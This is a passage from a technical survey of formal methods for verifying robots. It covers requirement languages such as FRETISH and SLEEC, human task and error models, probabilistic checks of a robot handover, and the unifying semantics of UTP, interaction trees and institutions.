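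FRET, NASA's tool for writing requirements, does not depend on a particular design notation. Its language, FRETISH, is a restricted form of English in which a requirement has slots for a condition, a component, a time limit and a response. For the patrol robot, an engineer could write "when hazard, the robot shall within 3 seconds satisfy stopped". FRET translates these sentences into temporal logic. According to Baxter and colleagues, its language draws on experience from NASA applications, and engineers have used it to analyse requirements for Lockheed Martin challenge problems.

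FRET is useful before anybody has designed the software because a FRETISH requirement does not describe states, controllers or the steps from hazard to stop. "Hazard" is only a name until somebody connects it to a signal in the design. A RoboCert diagram, by contrast, refers to events that already exist in a RoboChart model, so RoboTool can check that the names and types match.

### Agent languages for decisions

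RoboChart can show that a robot stops when an event occurs, but has no built-in way to express why the robot decided to stop. Belief-desire-intention languages provide one. Dennis explains in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that an agent's beliefs are its information about itself and the world, which may be wrong or incomplete. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The programmer writes plans that select actions according to beliefs and goals. In GWENDOLEN, one of these languages, a plan has a trigger, a guard that refers to beliefs and goals, and a list of steps.

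In a small example from Dennis, an agent has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is one. A model checker can try all four combinations of these beliefs. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the agent drives on when it believes there is both an obstacle and a path. Dennis reports that mistakes about several things happening at once are typical of those model checking finds.

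The property that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle can be written as

□(B obstacle → ◇A stop)

where B means that the agent believes something and A that it takes an action. The property can hold even if the sensor misses a box, because it concerns the decision and not the box. This is useful when investigators need to know whether a robot had bad information or made a bad choice. It also helps with the Verifiability Node's aim of verifying why a system acts as it does.

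The drawback is that much of the physical detail has to be handled outside the agent. An agent usually receives yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery is low, while other software handles the numbers. The property language for these agents also cannot express time limits. When Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that a vehicle could join a convoy within a set time, they had to build a separate, simpler model with clocks.

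### What mission notations can express

Someone who deploys a robot may want to describe only its mission and leave the workings of each action to its programmers. Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026), in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, compared four notations for this purpose and found no standard. They modelled 11 scenarios, including hospital deliveries and warehouse work, in all four. The table summarises some of the differences:

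| Notation | How it represents a mission | What it expresses directly | What is awkward or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree | A tree of actions and conditions that the robot re-evaluates at regular intervals | Sequences, alternatives after a failure, parallel actions | Repetition needs a custom node; limited support for human tasks |
| State machine | States with arrows that events trigger | Reactions to events, repetition | No separate construct for a sequence; limited support for human tasks |
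| Hierarchical task network | Large tasks that a planner breaks into smaller ones | Several ways to do a task, with conditions for each | Can permit parallel actions but not demand them; repetition needs recursion |
| Business process diagram (BPMN) | A flowchart with a separate area for each participant | Coordination among robots, people and other systems | More than 200 kinds of element; little adoption in robotics |

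Suppose the patrol robot has to reach aisle 3 and then scan it. In a behaviour tree, the designer can put the condition "in aisle 3" before the action "drive to aisle 3", so that the robot drives only if the condition is false. If somebody pushes the robot out of the aisle during the scan, the condition fails at the next evaluation and the robot drives back. In a state machine, the designer would have to draw an arrow for this case. A task network would suit a robot that has to choose between two routes to the aisle, and BPMN would suit a patrol in which a guard has to unlock a door.

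Some of these notations do not compete directly with RoboChart. Filippone and colleagues assume that the robot's individual actions already work, so the whole Movement machine could sit inside a single action of a behaviour tree. An engineer might reasonably use both notations, provided that both models define the action's success and failure in the same way.

Filippone and colleagues checked their findings with 29 experts, about a third of those they invited. All the invitees had written works that the study drew on, so they knew the subject but may have favoured their own notations. Only 10 of the experts reported experience with task networks, compared with 27 for state machines, so more of them could draw on experience to check the findings on state machines.

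### The cost of many languages

RoboStar alone offers RoboChart, RoboSim, RoboWorld and two forms of RoboCert. Baxter and colleagues cite a survey of 100 controlled forms of English, the earliest from 1930. Each notation means more to learn and more tooling to maintain, and if its developers lose their funding, its users may be left with models that no current tool can open.

RoboStar's designers reply that their notations resemble ones that engineers already use. RoboChart looks like UML, and RoboSim's block diagrams replace physical descriptions that roboticists already write in more cumbersome formats. The resemblance makes a diagram easier to read, but a UML user may not expect a RoboChart operation to take no time, and could draw a plausible model with the wrong behaviour.

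Automation is a stronger reply. Cavalcanti and colleagues want engineers to change the design model and regenerate the simulation and proofs, instead of updating several versions by hand. They also argue that it is much cheaper to correct a model than a program. Baxter and colleagues make RoboWorld itself easier to maintain by translating its sentences into an intermediate form before giving them a mathematical meaning, so the English wording can change without a rewrite of the semantics. Their grammar also builds on an existing library that covers 38 languages.

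Avoiding a new notation does not always make a project simpler. If nobody writes down that the patrol robot needs a dry floor, the assumption still exists, but only in a programmer's memory or in the choice of tests. Specialists also don't all have to learn every notation. A safety officer can read a RoboWorld document without knowing how to draw a state machine, though somebody on the team has to understand how the two connect.

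AI coding agents should reduce the work of maintaining translators and writing first drafts of models, although Yan and colleagues report limited accuracy in published attempts to translate English requirements into temporal logic with language models. A person still has to judge whether a draft expresses what the team meant, which is easier in controlled English than in CSP. AI may therefore weaken the objection about maintenance more than the one about learning, because people will still need to read the notations they rely on.

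## Notations for people and for social requirements

A RoboChart model of the patrol robot might include an event `takeOver`, which occurs when a security guard starts driving the robot by remote control. This event leaves out much of what matters to a human-factors specialist, who studies how people work with machines. The guard may be watching several screens and miss the robot's request for help. After a week of false alarms, the guard may no longer trust the requests. At the end of a night shift, the guard may respond slowly or press the wrong button. The guard may also forget to hand control back.

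RoboChart represents people only through the inputs and outputs of the robot's platform, so none of this appears in the model. Human-factors specialists often record it in a hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into tasks and subtasks and lists who does each one, with which device and how quickly. The analysis is usually a document or spreadsheet, which a model checker cannot read.

### Task models and human error

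Matthew Bolton's Enhanced Operator Function Model gives a task tree a formal meaning. Each activity has conditions for when a person may start it, repeat it and consider it finished. Software translates the tree for a model checker, which searches it together with a model of the machine. The software can also generate human errors by letting the modelled person skip an action, repeat it or do a different one instead, up to a limit the analyst sets.

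Suppose the guard has to acknowledge the robot's request, switch to manual control, drive the robot clear and switch back to automatic. With at most one error, there are 21 possible sequences: the correct one, four with a skipped step, four with a repeated step and twelve with a wrong step. Searching these sequences shows which errors matter, but not how often people make them. In one sequence, the guard skips the last step and the robot never resumes its patrol. The designer could make the robot take back control after a minute without input, but it might then drive off while the guard was still deciding where to steer.

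In *RoboScene*, Hendry, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) present a notation for specialists who do not write formal models. They first interviewed 14 people who work on robots in industry, including human-factors engineers. The resulting notation, like RoboCert, is based on UML sequence diagrams, with a line for each person or device. A message from a person to themselves represents a decision, and a wait with a minimum and a maximum represents how long the decision may take. Separate diagrams can show the same scenario with an attentive pilot and a tired one.

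Hendry and colleagues tried the notation on a drone that a search-and-rescue team uses in the Brecon Beacons in Wales. The technology company Thales supplied a task analysis with 121 tasks, and they diagrammed the part that covers an area search. This exposed several gaps. The task "set return to home" matched nothing that the drone could do, and the experts explained that the handheld controller stores the home position. Another task was so vague that the human-factors team had to expand its analysis. Nobody had recorded how long decisions take, so a human-factors engineer supplied ranges.

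Hendry and colleagues then checked whether the search always ends within 170 time units of the start of the flight plan. The first check failed because the software model lacked deadlines. After they consulted the experts and added deadlines, the property held for an ideal crew, a tired operator and an operator under pressure. However, when one of RoboScene's own deadlines covers a person's decision, it removes every run in which the person takes longer, so it assumes that the person decides in time and provides no evidence that they do.

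The specialists understood the questions well enough to correct the models. But the interviews took place before the notation existed, so they do not show that a psychologist could draw or check a RoboScene diagram alone.

### Random behaviour

A range of decision times does not show how likely a slow decision is. Livia Lestingi's group in Milan adds probabilities. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) observes that most formal work on robots concerns the robot's internal structure, and focuses instead on the people around it. The group's later work includes *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, 2023). The group models people and robots as hybrid automata, which combine separate modes, such as walking and resting, with quantities that change continuously, such as fatigue.

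Statistical model checking runs such a model many times with random choices and counts how often a property holds. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to make

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 runs, however many states the model has. The method therefore avoids state explosion, but it gives an estimate instead of a proof. The estimate also applies only to the modelled people. If the fatigue rates came from rested young volunteers, a million runs would still describe rested young volunteers.

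### Rules about how to treat people

Other requirements concern how a robot should treat people. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn these norms, abbreviated as SLEEC, into rules that a tool can check. Ethicists, lawyers, users and engineers first choose principles, such as respect for a person's autonomy. They then find an observable proxy for each principle, such as whether the person assents, and connect it to something the robot can detect.

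Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule covers falls:

`when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

Out of respect for autonomy, the rule has an exception, or "defeater":

`unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

Another rule covers fire:

`when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`

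The rules can conflict, although each looks reasonable alone. If the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the fire rule requires a call by the third minute, but the exception forbids one until the fourth. The refinement checker FDR can detect this conflict automatically once a tool has translated the rules into tock-CSP, the timed language behind RoboChart.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds after the fall, the deadline for the call is then at least two minutes after the fall, which leaves at least a minute to call once the ban ends. But if the alarm sounds first and the robot waits 90 seconds before calling, a fall and a refusal at that moment would block the call for the 30 seconds left before the deadline. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids the problem.

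A worse fault in the fall rule is that an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would treat silence as a refusal and leave the person on the floor. A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, can detect this if somebody has stated that the robot must be able to summon help for an unresponsive person. The repair limits the ban to responsive people, so the robot needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. Neither tool can determine whether a conscious person with a cognitive impairment should be able to refuse help. If the people involved cannot agree on the rules, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the robot and consider that a good outcome.

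The word "unless" needs an exact meaning. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. In some earlier formal versions, "unless" means "or", so the rule is satisfied if the robot opens the curtains, the user is undressed, or the user is highly distressed. The robot could then do nothing for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed, although the last exception requires it to open the curtains. In the SLEEC language, the last exception that applies takes priority.

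### Handing over a table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examines how BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body, hands a table leg to a person as they assemble a table together. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. Webster and colleagues set targets of 95% successful handovers in a factory and 60% in a research laboratory.

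They examined the handover with the probabilistic model checker PRISM, a simulator that ran the robot's real code, and physical experiments. At first, PRISM gave a success rate of almost 100%, while 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. The simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg, which the PRISM model did not allow for. The real robot dropped it in only three of 100 trials without a person. Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded.

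Webster and colleagues used these experiments to correct the other two models. The simulator's success rate rose to 87.8% over 500 runs. The PRISM model took several steps:

| Version of the PRISM model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Each sensor reading correct 95% of the time (a guess) | Almost 100% |
| Sensor error rates from the experiments | Almost 100% |
| Only one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
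| Dropped legs included | 88.2% |
| Software crashes included | 88.0% |

The first two versions were too optimistic because the modelled sensors could take repeated readings for up to 100 seconds. The experimental error rates already covered whole handovers, so each sensor should be modelled with only one reading.

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last PRISM result is the product of four success rates, for the grip, the pressure sensor, the location sensor and the software:

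0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three come from the same 100 handovers that gave 88%, so the model could hardly have produced a different answer. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the close match overstates the simulator's accuracy. The experimental figure is also much less precise than the match suggests. If the handovers were independent, 88 successes in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 80 to 93%. That range is narrow enough to reject the factory target and accept the laboratory one without the model.

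The disagreements between the simulations and the experiments were more informative. One of the 500 simulations exposed a software crash that nobody had seen in the experiments. The simulated robot also passed every test of the requirement to hand over the leg when the person is ready, whereas the real robot failed 10 of 98. The simulator's check defined the person as ready when the sensors reported it, so it could not detect sensor errors.

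The study provides little evidence about inattentive people, because the volunteers practised until they had succeeded three times in a row and all were ready in every test. The experiments therefore did not test whether the robot keeps hold of the leg when the person is not ready. PRISM gave a probability of 1 that it does, but in a model where the person always cooperates and the sensors never report readiness by mistake.

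The study drew more on people's behaviour than on their expertise, although the robot's users did advise on how long the release should take. A factory manager could easily compare the resulting 88% with a target, but the formal model behind it was about 300 lines of PRISM code, which would mean little to most human-factors specialists. The model records a 7.1% sensor error because the videos showed that the pressure sensor failed when volunteers pulled more gently than usual. A human-factors specialist might have questioned that number, asking why some people pulled gently and whether a tired worker would do so more often.

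### Requirements for a robot that helps people dress

Safety specialists studied a robot that guides a person's arms into a garment and listed what the user or the robot could do wrong at each stage of the task. Other researchers then turned these hazards into 146 requirements in ordinary English. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated all of them into FRETISH, the restricted English of NASA's requirements tool FRET. An expert on the dressing robot reviewed the original requirements and spent about ten hours over ten weeks explaining unclear ones.

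Many of the questions concerned vague words. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five ticks of the model's clock in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from the expert's experience of dressing experiments, since FRET can only show that a number is missing. Once a number is written down, others can challenge it. For example, a robot that detected each possible collision independently with probability 0.9 would have a 41% chance of missing at least one out of five.

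The translation also changed the number of requirements. One hazard, a user who obstructs the robot's path, led to three duties: pause and remind the user to stay still, warn a user who moves out of range, and make an emergency stop if a collision is likely. The first of these matched a requirement from another stage of the task. After splitting and merging, 117 distinct requirements remained. In 70% of them, the robot must respond immediately or do one thing before another. "Immediately" means at the same step of the model, so a real robot still needs a limit on its response time.

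FRET then checked whether any robot could satisfy the requirements together. It found problems in four of the six categories, mostly because nobody had specified the robot's starting state. It also found a conflict about spoken commands. One requirement was to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, but two others required the robot to use another channel, such as a gesture, before confirming a command that was incomplete or drowned out by background noise.

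Chakraborty and colleagues propose that the robot use the other channel before it confirms an ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but do not report the result. Their revision removes the duty to confirm, so a robot that never confirmed any command would satisfy the revision.

The dressing expert could read at least the finished sentences, and checked each one against the intended behaviour while a FRET expert checked the formal side. In a typical sentence, when corrective action becomes necessary, the robot "shall within 30 seconds satisfy" a condition called `corrective_action_applied`. This is much easier to read than the temporal logic that FRET generates from it, but readable sentences can still lose meaning. One original requirement was that the robot listen for the user while it was speaking, and another was that it stop speaking when the user spoke. Both became the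 same FRETISH sentence about stopping once the robot detects speech, which a robot that never listens would satisfy.

### Reporting results to non-specialists

A specialist who can read a requirement may still not understand the result of checking it. Calinescu and colleagues describe a case where the home robot finishes fetching ingredients before it helps somebody who has fallen. The tool returns a list of events, with a `tock` for each minute that passes. An engineer can count five `tock` events between the fall and the emergency call. A carer would probably prefer to read that the robot went on fetching ingredients for three minutes and called for help a minute too late.

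*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and a doctor, wrote 233 SLEEC rules and found 40 problems with the help of an earlier version of the tool. They struggled with typing mistakes that the tool did not explain and with reports that listed every sensor value at every moment. Kolyakov and colleagues then added error messages and limited the reports to the values relevant to the conflict.

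A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer then repaired faulty rules with both versions. All four were faster with the new one, and the average time to resolve a conflict fell by about 43%. But each person worked on different cases with each version, and the new version could also complete rules automatically. The study reports the speed of the repairs but not their quality. The new reports were less helpful when they listed nine possibly relevant rules, since readers had to work through them all.

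In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, Salehi Fathabadi (2026) expects unreadable results to lead to "certification theatre", in which a system meets its formal requirements but the people affected cannot understand or challenge them. She also argues that verification should check whether trust responds sensibly to evidence, rather than treat trust as a fixed level. For example, a guard who trusts the patrol robot just as much after three failures has not learned from them. The paper gives example formulas for this check but reports no test with users.

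### Whether people can be modelled well enough for proof

Webster and colleagues themselves call it "extremely unlikely" that a PRISM model will ever capture human behaviour in full. This is a convincing objection to predicting what people will do. No proof can establish that the guard will notice an alert, and the attentive person in the handover model was an assumption. However, several useful results don't depend on such predictions.

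The conflict between the fall rule and the fire rule follows from the rules themselves, so finding it doesn't require a model of how often people fall or refuse help. If the model lets a person press any button at any time, a model checker can also show that no sequence of presses leaves the patrol robot under manual and automatic control at once. This result holds for tired, confused and malicious guards without a theory of how each behaves, but only for the buttons in the model.

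Other properties cannot be proved if people are free to do anything, because no brakes can protect somebody who jumps in front of the robot. The engineer then has to state a limit on what people do. The patrol robot needs up to 2.1 seconds to react and stop from 1 m/s, and travels 1.1 metres in that time. A person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers another 2.9 metres. The robot will therefore stop before they meet if nobody moves faster than 1.4 m/s and its sensor detects everyone from at least 4 metres away. The tests with boxes covered only 1.1 metres, so they do not support the condition on the sensor. A human-factors specialist can judge the limit on speed without reading the proof, and might well point out that people run when they are late for a shift.

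Probabilities of human behaviour need the most caution because they depend on who took part. Eight of BERT 2's ten volunteers had a background in robotics. Their results showed no significant effect of experience, but a real effect could easily go undetected in a group that small. The 88% is a reasonable estimate for willing, practised adults in a laboratory, but a factory would have to measure its own workers.

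## Giving different notations one mathematical meaning

Specialists who model the patrol robot express stopping in different ways. In a simple model with three modes, the robot stops when a variable takes the value `stopped`. In a RoboChart model, `stop` may be an event that the software sends. In the control engineer's equations, the robot stops when its velocity reaches zero. These need not happen at the same time. If the software sends `stop` while the robot is moving at 1 m/s, brakes that slow it at 0.5 m/s² take two seconds to halt it. A proof that `stop` follows every hazard therefore does not show anything about velocity until somebody connects the event to the equations.

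The Verifiability Node proposed writing such connections in Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), which the computer scientists Tony Hoare and He Jifeng set out in a 1998 book. UTP aims to find the basic ideas behind different programming and modelling languages, as Foster, Baxter and colleagues (2019) explain in *Unifying Semantic Foundations for Automated Verification Tools in Isabelle/UTP*.

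### Programs as relations

UTP describes a program as a relation between what an observer could record before and after it runs. The name x stands for a variable's initial value and x′ for its final value. If the robot's state consists of a speed v and a battery charge b, the assignment v := 0 becomes

v′ = 0 ∧ b′ = b

Without the second half, the battery could have any charge afterwards. Two programs can run in sequence if the first can end in a state where the second can start. An if-statement becomes an "or" in which either the condition holds and the first branch relates the two states, or the condition fails and the second branch does.

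A specification is also a relation, usually a looser one. For example, v′ ≤ v means the robot does not speed up. Program Q refines specification P, written P ⊑ Q, when Q implies P for all observations. If speeds are never negative, the assignment v := 0 refines v′ ≤ v, because a final speed of zero cannot exceed the initial speed.

In this simple theory, an endless loop has no final state, so its relation is "false". Because "false" implies everything, a robot whose software hangs would satisfy every specification. Foster, Hur and Woodcock (2024) point out in *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* that a deadlocked program, which can do nothing more, also becomes "false", so the theory cannot distinguish it from an endless loop.

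### Designs and a refinement by hand

Designs repair the flaw with two more observations: ok is true if the program has started, and ok′ is true if it has finished. A design with precondition P and postcondition Q is

(P ⊢ Q) = (ok ∧ P ⇒ ok′ ∧ Q)

If the program starts when P holds, it must finish and make Q true. If P does not hold, anything may happen. An endless loop is now a design that guarantees nothing, so it no longer refines a specification that requires the program to finish.

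Suppose the patrol robot travels at up to 1 m/s and has at least 1 metre between it and a box. It must come to rest without hitting the box. With speed v and distance d, the specification is

S = (0 ≤ v ≤ 1 ∧ d ≥ 1) ⊢ (v′ = 0 ∧ d′ ≥ 0)

At 0.5 m/s², the braking distance is v²/(2 × 0.5), or v² metres. If the robot starts braking at once, its behaviour is

K = (v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²) ⊢ (v′ = 0 ∧ d′ = d − v²)

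The refinement S ⊑ K needs two checks:

1. K's precondition must hold whenever S's does. If v is between 0 and 1, then v² is at most 1, and d is at least 1, so d ≥ v².
2. Under S's precondition, K's postcondition must imply S's. The final speed is zero in both, and d′ = d − v² ≥ 1 − 1 = 0.

Both checks succeed. On the wet floor, K's precondition would require 1.67 metres at 1 m/s, so the first check would fail. The values v = 1 and d = 1 are a counterexample.

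### Healthiness conditions

Some relations describe impossible behaviour. If the observations include a clock, the relation clock′ = clock − 1 makes time run backwards. UTP excludes such relations with healthiness conditions, which are functions such as

HT(P) = (P ∧ clock ≤ clock′)

HT leaves a sensible relation unchanged, but turns clock′ = clock − 1 into "false". A relation P is healthy when HT(P) = P. Applying HT a second time has no further effect, so its result is always healthy.

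According to *Angelic Processes* (2015), a theory in UTP consists of a set of observations, healthiness conditions, and operators for building programs. In their 2019 paper, Foster and colleagues build a small theory of timed programs from the clock, HT and an operator that waits for n units. They prove, for example, that waiting m units and then n units is the same as waiting m + n. General laws about relations still apply, because timed programs are relations. *Automated Verification of Reactive and Concurrent Programs by Calculation* (2020) presents it as a major advantage of UTP that researchers can add conditions and operators and keep the theorems they have already proved.

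Designs also form a theory. One condition excludes relations that predict results before the program has started, and another excludes specifications that require a program never to finish.

### What is lost between theories

Two models may record different observations, so their theories need a link. Let F turn a timed relation into an untimed one by forgetting the clock. Let G turn an untimed relation into a timed one by allowing any amount of time to pass. For every untimed Q and every healthy timed P,

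G(Q) ⊑ P exactly when Q ⊑ F(P)

A pair of functions related in this way is a Galois connection. An engineer can prove on the simpler untimed model that the robot ends a manoeuvre at rest, then use the connection to transfer the result to the timed model.

The connection also shows what gets lost. Suppose P requires the robot to be at rest within three seconds. F(P) drops the deadline and requires only that the robot end at rest. G cannot restore the deadline, so G(F(P)) lets the robot take any length of time. Nothing is lost in the other direction, because F(G(Q)) = Q. *Angelic Processes* includes a map of several theories, including designs and CSP, that distinguishes links of this kind from exact matches.

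### Events, refusals and time

Initial and final values poorly describe a robot that patrols all night, so reactive theories add observations of what happens while the program runs. The variable tr holds the sequence of events so far, wait is true while the program is waiting for an interaction, and ref holds the events that the program refuses while it waits. One healthiness condition, R1, requires the old value of tr to be a prefix of the new one, so a program can only add to its history.

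These observations, together with ok, are enough to give CSP a meaning. For example, a process that accepts `hazard` and then offers only `stop` refuses every event except `stop` after the trace ⟨hazard⟩. Refusals can also be used to identify the robot that never leaves its dock, since it refuses `start`.

In tock-CSP, the event `tock` marks the passage of one time unit. The trace ⟨hazard, tock, tock, stop⟩ describes a robot that stops two time units after a hazard. A model can express a deadline of two units by refusing a third `tock` until `stop` has occurred. If the rest of the system is not ready for `stop` by then, time in the model cannot advance, so engineers also need to check that time can always advance.

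State machines fit the same theory. *Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP* (Foster, Baxter and colleagues, 2018) turns a RoboChart machine into a loop with an extra variable for the active state. In each round, the program runs that state's entry action and offers all the arrows whose guards hold. When an arrow's trigger occurs, it runs the state's exit action and the arrow's action, then updates the active state. The result is a relation, so an engineer can compare it with a specification by refinement.

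To connect the three meanings of "stop", an engineer can now put the mode, the trace, the clock and the velocity into one set of observations and write that, if `stop` occurs at time t and speed v, the velocity is zero from time t + v/B until the next command to move. The theory of continuous motion takes more work, but the form of the connection is the same. UTP cannot provide the braking rate B or detect a missing connection.

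### Lenses for models with different states

A software team may store the robot's state as a record with named fields, while a control team uses a list of numbers. Isabelle/UTP, the version of UTP for the theorem prover Isabelle, handles both with lenses. A lens is a pair of functions: get(s) reads a value from state s, and put(s, x) returns the state with that value replaced by x. It obeys three laws:

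- get(put(s, x)) = x, so reading returns what was just written.
- put(put(s, y), x) = put(s, x), so a later write replaces an earlier one.
- put(s, get(s)) = s, so writing back the current value changes nothing.

Two lenses are independent if writing to one does not affect the other. This definition makes it possible to write a general law for when two assignments can be reordered, whatever form the state takes. It also applies to a single entry in an array or one part of a larger component.

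Lenses can also describe the error in the patrol robot's distances, where the sensor sits 0.2 metres behind the bumper. Let the state s be the distance from the sensor to a box. The sensor team's lens reads s. The control team's lens reads s − 0.2, and writes a bumper distance x by setting s to x + 0.2. Both lenses obey the three laws, but they are not independent. If the bumper distance is 1.1 metres, setting the sensor distance to 1.1 changes the bumper distance to 0.9, so a proof that assumed it was still 1.1 would fail.

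### State machines in Isabelle

UTP began as theory on paper, according to *Unifying Theories of Reactive Design Contracts* (2017). Isabelle/UTP later implemented it as a tool that represents programs as functions in Isabelle's own logic, so Isabelle's existing proof automation works on them.

The 2019 paper demonstrates this with a program that calculates factorials. Running it symbolically on 4 gives 24. A proof in Hoare logic, a system of rules for preconditions and postconditions, shows that, for every input, the answer is correct if the program finishes. Isabelle derives both the execution rules and the proof rules from the same relation, and a further theorem connects them, so an execution that follows these rules cannot end in a state that violates a proved postcondition.

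In their 2018 work on RoboChart, Foster and colleagues applied the approach to GasAnalysis, the machine that interprets the chemical detector's readings, to show that it cannot deadlock. Their specification required that, whenever the machine waits, there is at least one event it does not refuse. They proved an induction law that reduces the proof to one check for the initial state and one for each non-final state. Isabelle split the resulting six goals into 18 logical statements and proved all but three at once. Its Sledgehammer tool, which calls external automatic provers, found proofs for those three.

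One of those three statements was that an analysis can have only two results, gas or no gas. If a programmer added a third result for a broken sensor, no arrow would lead out of the Analysis state for that result, and this proof would fail. A model checker could also find that fault, but the possible gas readings would have to be limited to a small, finite set. The Isabelle proof covers lists of readings of any length.

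The method handled only a single machine, without clocks, nested states, shared variables or operations. It would have needed extending to check the detector's Movement machine, which relies on a clock. In 2019 Foster and colleagues also still listed translating two decades of handwritten UTP theories into Isabelle as a major task. Later additions include the theory of probabilistic programs in *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (Ye, Woodcock and Foster, 2023).

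### A semantics that can run

UTP relations are good for proofs, but a computer usually cannot run them directly. Interaction trees can be used for both proof and execution. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026), which applies them to processor instructions, describes three kinds of node: one ends the program with a result, one takes a silent internal step, and one performs a visible event and continues according to the response. The trees can be infinite, so they can represent a robot that never finishes.

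Foster, Hur and Woodcock (2021) brought interaction trees to Isabelle in *Formally Verified Simulations of State-Rich Processes using Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL*, which was partly funded by the Verifiability Node's grant. In their version, a visible node holds a menu of possible events, each leading to another tree. An empty menu is a deadlock and an endless series of silent steps is an endless loop, so the trees distinguish two faults that plain relations don't separate. Isabelle can turn a tree into a program that shows the menu and lets a user choose the next event. On a laptop processor, the program took about three seconds per step for a model of a storage buffer with 850 cells, and about 50 seconds for one with 5,000.

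In the 2024 paper, Foster and colleagues connect the trees to two older theories, UTP and CSP. They prove that assignments, sequences, conditionals and loops, when expressed as trees, relate initial states to final states as they do in UTP. They also define each tree's traces, refusals and endless loops in the style of CSP, and prove that these satisfy several standard CSP conditions.

However, these trees represent only deterministic CSP, where the same event cannot lead to two behaviours. If a designer draws two arrows labelled `hazard` from the patrol robot's moving state, one to stopped and one to turning, standard CSP allows the robot to follow either. In the 2021 and 2024 versions, the choice operator removes any event that both sides offer, so the robot refuses `hazard`. Ye and colleagues later added operators that resolve such choices by a fixed order, so a user animating the model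 would see only one of the two behaviours. A property that holds in that animation could fail when the robot takes the other arrow.

Even "interaction tree" has more than one exact meaning. In the original version, for the theorem prover now called Rocq, a visible node contains one event and a continuation for each response, rather than a menu. Nowak and Rusu (2026), in *Domain Theory Meets Interaction Trees in Rocq*, define the trees differently again. They compare programs through approximations that terminate, which removes the need for some artificial silent steps. Researchers will need to prove a link between these versions to combine their results.

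### Institutions

Institution theory connects notations without turning all their models into relations. Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall developed it in the 1980s to describe what logics have in common. An institution consists of vocabularies, the sentences each vocabulary allows, the models that interpret them, and a definition of when a model satisfies a sentence. Its central rule is that changing the vocabulary must not change what is true. For example, if an engineer renames `stopped` to `halted` in both a model and a property, this must not affect whether the model satisfies the property.

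A translation between two institutions sends sentences one way and models the other. Take the requirement □(hazard → ◇stopped) from temporal logic. In higher-order logic, which Isabelle uses, the translated sentence is

∀t (hazard(t) → ∃u ≥ t stopped(u))

where t and u are natural numbers that stand for moments. A model N of this second kind determines which facts hold at each moment, so one can read it back as a trace. If α translates sentences and β reads models back, the translation must satisfy

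β(N) ⊨ φ exactly when N ⊨ α(φ)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Every trace comes from some such N, so an engineer can prove the translated requirement in Isabelle and conclude that the original holds. The Heterogeneous Tool Set (Hets) puts this idea into practice by maintaining a network of logics and translations and passing problems along it to existing provers.

Institutions leave each logic intact, which is attractive if a team already has a good prover for it. UTP requires more rebuilding, but then lets engineers compare a program in one notation directly with a specification in another. With UTP's Galois connections, engineers can drop a deadline and still know which conclusions are safe. The institution rule requires exact agreement, so a timed requirement has no valid translation into a logic that cannot express time. Under either approach, someone has to specify that a `stop` event should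 lead to zero velocity. UTP seems the more natural choice for RoboChart, where engineers refine designs in stages, while institutions may need less work for a collection of separate requirements in well-understood logics.

### Which translations have proofs

A shared semantics is useful only if each diagram is translated into it correctly. Gleirscher and colleagues report that Luckcuck and colleagues had already identified missing translations between techniques as an obstacle to combining them. A faulty translation could be worse than a missing one, because it can produce a convincing proof about a different robot from the one the diagram describes.

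RoboTool, for example, generates CSP for the refinement checker FDR and separately converts the same diagram into a model for the probabilistic checker PRISM, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026). If one generator kept a `hazard` event that arrived during a turn and the other dropped it, the two checkers would analyse different robots. The evidence for the main translations varies widely:

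| Translation | Evidence that it is correct |
|---|---|
| RoboChart to CSP, by RoboTool | Published rules, but apparently no proof that the generator follows them |
| RoboChart to PRISM, by RoboTool | Apparently no proof that the result agrees with the CSP version |
| RoboChart to reactive programs in Isabelle (2018) | Isabelle proofs of the laws used, but no proof of agreement with the CSP version |
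| RoboChart to interaction trees (2023) | Handmade translations of two models, with five scenarios checked in FDR |
| Interaction trees to UTP relations | Isabelle proofs for the basic programming operators |
| Interaction trees to CSP observations | Isabelle proofs of several key properties, for deterministic processes |
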